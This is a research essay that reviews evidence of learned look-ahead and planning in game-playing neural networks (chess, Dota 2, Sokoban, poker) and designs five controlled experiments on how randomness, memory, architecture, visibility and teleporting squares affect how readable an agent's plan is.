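Two-player board games raise the same problem. Hamrick and colleagues note that Go is stochastic from each player's point of view, because a player can't fully predict the opponent's moves even with the whole board in view.

The best evidence of look-ahead against an opponent comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network of the chess program Leela, a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. But the paper tested the probe in positions where Leela finds a single best line of play, so a fixed plan is nearly enough. The result therefore doesn't show how well a probe would do when the opponent has several good replies.

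*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) followed up this work and found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves. It could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the distance varied greatly with the position. A contingent plan requires several sequences, but the network would also have to link each one to the opponent's reply that it responds to.

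In longer games, researchers have looked for an agent's goals instead of its moves. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) studied an agent that plays Dota 2, a team battle game, against live opponents. They trained a model on the agent's hidden states and found evidence that the agent planned towards subgoals minutes before carrying them out. An agent can keep the same subgoal while changing its route many times, so subgoals may be predictable much further ahead than individual moves.

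*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) tested for such long-range information in ForageWorld, a survival game where a recurrent agent searches a 96×96 world for food and water while predators pursue it. Linear decoders predicted the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a baseline based on the average distance the agent moves.

This is weaker evidence of a plan than it may seem, because a decoder given an agent's current position can use the agent's general habits, such as its frequent returns to its starting point. The result also depended on an extra training objective that required the network to output the agent's position. Without that objective, the decoders did no better than chance.

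The decoding method also works poorly for contingent plans. It predicts a single position and minimises the squared error, so its best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes. If the agent will go 20 squares left or 20 squares right, depending on where a predator appears, the best prediction is that the agent will stay in the middle.

If another character in the game is a partner, the agent may benefit from knowing what that partner is like. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained recurrent agents to cook soup with partners who worked at different speeds. Some agents could choose their partner's task, while others met the same range of partners but could not influence them. A linear probe could predict the partner's speed from both kinds of agent, but clearly less well from those without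 influence.

This is close to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that whether an agent has a readable model of another character depends partly on whether the agent can use that model. But influence over the partner also changes what the agent sees, since an agent that assigns the tasks can watch its partner do both. The probe also detects a lasting trait of the partner rather than its next move, so it would not show whether the agent had planned for what the partner might do.

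In a further experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues add controlled amounts of noise to the partner's behaviour. This varies unpredictability directly, but each agent meets partners across the whole range, from reliable to erratic. Measuring the effect of randomness would require training separate agents, each with a different amount of noise.

Poker combines random cards with opponents and hidden information. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on records of poker hands rather than having it play for reward. They decoded both the rank of a hand and its equity, which reflects its chance of winning. The probes were mostly nonlinear, so these quantities may be harder to read than the Sokoban plan. The study looked for beliefs about the hand and did not look for a plan.

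A limited search found no study that changes only a game's randomness and measures how interpretable the agents are. *decision transformer interpretability* describes a small grid world that would suit such a study. The agent has to reach a goal square while obstacles move at random on every step, regardless of what the agent does. The obstacles do not chase the agent, the goal stays in place, and a collision ends the episode, so the task has randomness without most of the other changes that came with Mini PacMan.

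## Designs for the missing experiments

Five experiments would fill the largest gaps in these comparisons. Four change the Sokoban agent or its game, and one trains two kinds of maze solver under the same conditions. The Sokoban work is the easiest to extend because Taufeeque and colleagues released their trained models, probes and code in 2024. Other researchers can start from a working agent and alter one setting.

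### Short runs and a fixed outcome

Taufeeque and colleagues trained five seeds each of the DRC(3,3), the DRC(1,1) and the ResNet, which took about 30 billion steps in all. New experiments could use shorter runs, since the agent of Bush and colleagues had a readable plan after 250 million steps. The competition between routes appears even earlier. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues followed it through the saved checkpoints of a DRC(3,3) with the measure

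W = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where self is the average weight connecting the channels for a direction to themselves, and cross is the average weight connecting them to channels for other directions. W rose from about −1 to 1 by 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of training. It reaches 1 as soon as self is positive and cross is negative, however small they are, so it shows that the directions compete but not how strongly. That is enough for a cheap pilot.

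Taufeeque and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each training adjustment, steadily over 2 billion steps, and at 250 million steps it was still at 88 percent of its starting value. New short runs should follow the same schedule and stop early. If they completed the whole decline in 250 million steps, they would differ from the existing checkpoints in schedule as well as in the chosen factor.

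Each Sokoban experiment would measure the same outcomes: one-square probe scores for box pushes and the agent's approach, the success rate of edits, and the number of channels that an automatic rule can label. The rule, taken from the 2025 study, calculates each channel's AUC, which is the chance that the channel is more active at a random square where a given move will happen than at a random square where it won't. It tries several spatial shifts and both signs, and labels the channel if the AUC exceeds 0.95. The rule identified box and agent channels with an F1 of 73.7 percent, measured against the researchers' manual labels.

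The rule found 38, 36, 35, 33 and 28 such channels in five independently trained networks, a standard deviation of 3.8. By the rough sample-size rule given earlier, five runs per arm would detect a difference of about seven channels, or a fifth of the average, though that estimate is optimistic for so few runs.

In the closest precedent, Taufeeque and colleagues let the agent stand still at a reduced penalty. They trained networks with three seeds at each of four penalties, using 800 million steps per network, or 9.6 billion in total. The share of levels solved ranged from about 60 to 70 percent, so even a small change to the reward may alter skill. The new experiments would therefore need many saved checkpoints to compare the agents at equal skill.

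### Repeated weights and remembered plans

The DRC(3,3) uses the same weights at each of its three ticks and carries its hidden state from one move to the next. Either feature could make it easier to explain. The first experiment crosses the two features to give four designs. In the separate-weight designs, each tick has its own copy of the three layers, which raises the parameter count from 1.29 million to about 2.18 million. In the reset designs, the experimenter erases the hidden state before every move, in both training and testing. All four designs apply nine layers per move and have three memory grids, whereas the DRC(9,1) has nine grids.

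The reset has to cover both parts of a ConvLSTM's memory, the cell state and the output passed to the next step, because erasing only the cell state would leave most of the memory in place. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every move, performance fell by 21 percent. The network solved no levels when they did the same to the output.

The table shows how readable the plan should be at equal skill under four explanations.

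| Explanation | Shared weights, carried state | Separate weights, carried state | Shared weights, reset state | Separate weights, reset state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory makes the plan readable | High | High | Low | Low |
| Repeated weights make it readable | High | Low | High | Low |
| It takes both | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Neither matters | High | High | High | High |

The ResNet results support the last row for probe scores, but the mechanism could match a different row. In the separate-weight networks, analysts should count how many of the nine sets of weights contain the plan-extension kernels. If the network has learned the same kernels three times, as the tree-climbing transformer learned the same operation in several layers, sharing weights adds little. Analysts should also train a probe at the first tick and apply it at the third to test whether the channels keep their meanings.

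Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) without a lasting memory, which covers a small part of this experiment, but that agent has no repetition to vary, and they measured only its success. They also used it to filter the medium levels, so this experiment should select levels by solution length instead.

The result could be misleading because a reset network has only nine layer applications to build its whole plan, so a poor plan might come from too little computation. A fifth arm can test this by giving a shared-weight reset network nine ticks per move, or 27 layer applications, without adding parameters. If its plan is as readable as the standard DRC's, the shortage of computation explains the difference.

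### Convolution and attention on the same mazes

The second experiment trains a convolutional network and a transformer on the mazes that Spies and colleagues used, which have no loops and therefore only one correct path. Both networks receive the same grid of symbols, the convolutional network as an image and the transformer as one token per square. Both learn from the same recorded solutions to predict the next move, with the same loss, number of examples and amount of tuning.

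Each network should output a single move. If the networks had to mark the whole path on a grid, training would require them to form a map of the plan, much as the choice of training targets produced hexagonal patterns in the grid-cell experiments. The experiment should test both networks for representations of the goal's position, the walls and the remaining route, because earlier studies looked for different concepts in different architectures.

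To vary the input format separately, the experimenter applies the same shuffle to the squares of every maze. This keeps all the information but breaks up the neighbouring squares that a convolutional network depends on. A transformer that learns a vector for each position and can attend to every square has no built-in information about which squares are neighbours. Its results should therefore be the same on both formats, apart from variation between seeds, which provides a check on the whole set-up. A third format, the list of connections, would link the transformer's results to those of Spies and colleagues. It suits a convolutional network badly because neighbouring entries in a shuffled list have no particular relation.

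If a map-like layout makes networks readable, one-square probes should work well on the convolutional network with ordered mazes and much worse with scrambled ones. If the task creates the map, routes should be readable from all the networks that solve the mazes equally well. If the input format explains the published differences, the transformer given a grid should resemble the convolutional network more than it resembles the transformer given a list.

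The convolutional network may learn little from fully scrambled mazes, in which case a low score would reflect poor play. Scrambling 5, 10 or 25 percent of the squares would show how readability changes while the network can still play well. One-square probes also favour the convolutional network, so the comparison needs a probe that reads the whole network as well. Because the transformers Stan and Terry stored connections differently, a result from one kind of position encoding would not apply to transformers in general.

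The comparison that Ivanitskiy and colleagues planned would also change the input format, and the one by Knutson and colleagues had no transformer.

### Hiding part of the board

In the third experiment, the agent sees only the squares within r squares of it in any direction, including diagonally. The radius r is 2, 4 or large enough to cover the whole board. The network, puzzles and rewards stay the same, and hidden squares appear in a colour that means "unknown". All the agents are DRC(3,3)s, since a feedforward network might be unable to play.

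Two more arms, both with r = 2, help to explain any drop in the scores:

- One agent receives the masked picture plus a second picture that contains only the hidden squares. It has all the information, but in an awkward form.
- The other sees each square permanently once it has come within range. It faces uncertainty but does not have to remember the layout.

If missing information makes plans harder to read, the score should fall for the masked agent and recover when the hidden squares are supplied as extra input. If the moving mask causes the trouble, both agents should score badly. When squares stay visible, the score should recover if the difficulty is remembering them, but stay low if the problem is uncertainty about squares the agent has never seen.

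The main weakness of this design is that the outcome has to include a belief about the hidden squares as well as a plan. Nobody can list every level that the Boxoban generator could produce, so researchers would have to train a separate network to estimate the correct probabilities from the history. If that network is poor, an agent with accurate beliefs will appear to be wrong. Testing the estimates on levels where the hidden squares are known would show whether they are calibrated, but a calibrated estimate can still be based on only some of the useful evidence.

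The mask also changes where the agent goes. With r = 4, an agent sees 25 of the 64 playable squares from a corner and all 64 from the middle, so it may walk to the middle to see more squares. This experiment therefore also needs scores on a common set of recorded episodes.

### Moves that slip

In the fourth experiment, each move fails with a probability of 0, 5 or 20 percent, leaving the agent where it is. The levels remain solvable, and no new positions become possible. This requires a small change to the released game code.

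Each slip also gives the DRC a thinking step, which is three more ticks on an unchanged board. At a 20 percent slip rate, an agent that needs 30 successful moves takes 37.5 steps on average, 7.5 of them extra thinking steps. Thinking steps improve the agent's plan, so randomness might appear to make plans more readable. A control arm blocks every fifth move, which adds thinking steps at the same average rate without randomness.

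If a slip leaves the agent in place, the agent only has to try again and needs no contingent plan. Another arm therefore uses sideways slips at a rate of 5 percent, which can push a box the wrong way. The agent must then either plan a response to such slips or take a route that avoids risky squares.

The rival explanations differ most clearly for moves far in the future:

| Explanation | Expected result as slips become more common |
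|---|---|
| Chance only limits what anyone can predict | Raw scores fall, but scores corrected for the ceiling stay level |
| The agent plans less far ahead | Corrected scores stay level for the next few moves and fall for distant ones |
| The agent prepares for several outcomes | Activations before a sideways slip predict the response better than the new position alone |

The automatic rule also separates short-term channels from long-term ones, which are better at predicting a move 50 steps ahead than the next move. Fewer long-term channels would suggest shorter plans, but the five existing networks have only two to five each, so the count could not fall far. Probe scores at different distances would be a more sensitive measure.

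The 0.95 cutoff could give misleading results in this experiment, because slips can lower a channel's AUC just as they lower a raw probe score. Researchers should apply the rule to recorded episodes without slips for every network.

As a useful first stage, researchers can run the existing DRCs on slippery boards without further training and calculate the corrected scores. Because the weights haven't changed, a sound correction should give about the same scores as before in ordinary positions. If it doesn't, the researchers can repair the measure before training new networks.

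Mini PacMan offers a similar comparison in a game with opponents. Guez and colleagues mention an earlier, deterministic version and use one in which each ghost moves with probability 0.95 at every step. Training the same agent on both versions would change little besides the randomness, although the random version also slows the ghosts by 5 percent.

### Squares that teleport

Sokoban's local rules are one reason Bush and colleagues probed single squares, and the DRC's extension kernels also rely on those rules. The fifth experiment weakens the connection between moves and neighbouring squares.

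Some floor squares come in coloured pairs, and an agent that steps onto one emerges at its partner. The share of floor squares that teleport the agent is 0, 5, 10 or 20 percent. Each level has new pairs, so the network can't store their positions in its weights. These squares act as ordinary floor for boxes. Box routes therefore remain local while some agent routes do not, so the two can be compared within a single network. The distance estimate in the existing A* solver also remains valid, because it concerns only the boxes.

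If readability depends on local rules, the agent's route should become harder to read as teleporters become more common, while the box routes stay readable. If readability depends only on a memory laid out like the board, both kinds of route should stay readable because each square can still hold its own direction, though the mechanism would have to change because an ordinary extension kernel cannot connect a teleporter to a distant partner.

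The extra complexity of the game could also cause a drop in scores. To test this, one control arm keeps the same 20 percent share but places partners only two squares apart, a distance ordinary convolutions can cross in two layer applications. If scores fall equally for near and distant partners, distance is not the cause.

The pooling shortcut, pool-and-inject, could connect distant teleporter partners. If a channel becomes active when a route reaches a red square, the channel's maximum over the board can carry that information to every other red square at once. Guez and colleagues found that removing pool-and-inject slowed early learning in Sokoban but did not change final performance. Two more arms without pool-and-inject, at 0 and 20 percent, would show whether the agent depends on it when teleporters are present.

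Only the squares the agent crosses while walking between pushes test the prediction, so only those should be scored. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's channels copy the box routes, shifted by a square to where the agent will stand, and separately compute a path to each box. The copied parts could remain readable even if the network no longer represented the agent's own path clearly. Teleporters shorten some of the walks between pushes, so the comparison needs levels with similar solution lengths.

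The DRC can probably learn such links. Guez and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100 percent after a billion steps in Boxworld, where the agent uses coloured keys to open boxes of the same colour elsewhere on the board. However, they measured only performance, and Boxworld differs from Sokoban in many other ways.

### What to run first

The table assumes five new networks per arm and uses existing DRC(3,3) networks as the standard Sokoban agents. Maze solvers that learn from recorded solutions use no environment steps, so the amount of training they need can't be measured on the same scale.

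| Order | Experiment | New networks | Steps at 250 million per network | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slips | 20 | 5.0 billion | A small change to the game |
| 2 | Weights and memory | 20 | 5.0 billion | New network code, and more computation for the nine-tick arm |
| 3 | Maze architectures | 25 | None | Tuning two designs on two or three formats |
| 4 | Teleporters | 30 | 7.5 billion | New levels and optimal solutions |
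| 5 | Visible radius | 20 | 5.0 billion | Reference beliefs, and probably longer training |

The experiment on slips comes first because there is little evidence about randomness, the change is simple, and the game's simulator provides the ceiling. The experiment on weights and memory is almost as easy to run, but the ResNet results already make one answer fairly likely, so it would probably be less informative. The maze experiment would remove more confounds than any other, but it would require tuning two quite different designs.

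The teleporter experiment tests the most specific explanation for the success of the Sokoban work, but it requires a modified game with new levels. The visibility experiment is relevant to a wider range of agents. It ranks last because exact reference beliefs are hard to calculate, and it would rank higher if someone built a small puzzle in which they were easy to calculate.

Together, the four Sokoban experiments need 90 networks and 22.5 billion steps, about three-quarters of what Taufeeque and colleagues used for their original 15 networks. Training every network for the full 2 billion steps would take about 180 billion. Steps are only a rough measure of the resources required because they leave out network size, hardware and analysts' time.

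### What each study should report

Researchers should publish their concepts, probe widths, choice of layers and rules for what counts as a successful edit before they see the results. Choosing these without any exploration would be risky, since the concepts that suited Sokoban failed in Mini PacMan. Researchers could explore one network from each arm, fix the measures, and then test them on the remaining seeds. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues followed roughly this order, studying one network by hand and then using the automatic rule to look for the same structures in four others.

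The rule searches over shifts and signs, which gives every channel several chances to pass, so each study should apply the same search to untrained copies of its agents. The rule's designers developed it on the DRC, so each study should also compare it with hand labels in every new architecture.

The equal analysis time recommended earlier could be 40 hours for each explored network, with results recorded after 10, 20 and 40 hours. The four Sokoban experiments have 18 new arms, and the standard agent brings the total to 19, so the analysis would take 760 hours.

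Where possible, analysts should also not know which condition they are analysing. This is practical in the experiment on slips, because the networks all have the same shape and the test episodes can come from ordinary levels. Analysts can't be kept unaware of the condition when comparing a convolutional network with a transformer, but they can write down what each edit should do and have a colleague who doesn't know the architecture score the resulting behaviour.

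For every arm, a comparison should report the components and behaviors that could not be explained, along with rejected hypotheses, unsuccessful edits and networks that never learned to play. Otherwise, an arm in which ten explanations failed before one worked would look the same as an arm in which the first one worked. Taufeeque and colleagues set a good example by listing 21 channels they could not label and two behaviors they could not explain: the agent sometimes alternates between boxes to save steps, and a tiny change, such as moving the agent by one square, can switch it to another plan.

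### Small games and larger systems

The results of these experiments might apply to little beyond Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, ResNets and flat LSTMs may learn different algorithms from the DRC's, and that networks for other games may too. Generalizing to large language models is harder still. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the most extensive explanations of those models hold only for particular prompts, while their own analysis of the DRC's weights applies to every input, so a condition that helps with one kind of explanation may not help with the other.

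Bush and colleagues compare the DRC's revision of its plans with the self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. The comparison is one reason to expect some connection, but the similarity is in behaviour, and the two systems could produce it in unrelated ways.

These experiments can disprove general claims. For example, one agent that keeps a fully readable plan on slippery boards would be enough to show that a readable plan doesn't require predictable rules. But a loss of ten points in Sokoban gives no estimate of the size of the loss in a language model.

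Researchers can also test directly whether a result transfers. After the Sokoban experiment on slips, they could predict the result for a maze agent, then for a much larger network, and publish each prediction before training. If the effect changed direction between the two small games, there would be no reason to expect it to hold in larger systems, while a consistent direction would strengthen the case for transfer but not settle it.

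### Testing the Sokoban factors together

The other objection is that changing one factor at a time may miss interactions. For example, slips might matter only when part of the board is hidden. Crossing weights with memory, and architecture with input format, covers only two of the possible pairs of factors.

The Sokoban experiments contain five factors that an experimenter can switch on or off: separate weights, reset memory, hidden squares, slips and teleporters. These give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but researchers could start by training agents for only the 16 with an even number of factors switched on. Those 16 are enough to estimate all five separate effects and all ten pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible. Hidden squares would have to stay visible once seen, so that agents without memory could still play.

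With two seeds per combination, this design takes 32 networks trained for 250 million steps each, or 8 billion steps in total. Each factor's effect is the difference between two averages of 16 networks. If results vary between seeds as much as they do in the existing DRCs, the experiment could detect an average difference of about four labelled channels, whereas a comparison with five runs per arm could only detect a difference of about seven or more. An interaction would have to be about twice as large as a single factor's effect to be detectable.

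This design should follow the slip and memory experiments. It has no arms for extra thinking time, short teleporters or awkward input formats, so it could show which factors matter but not why. Some combinations, such as a network with no memory on a board full of teleporters, might also play too badly to be worth probing.
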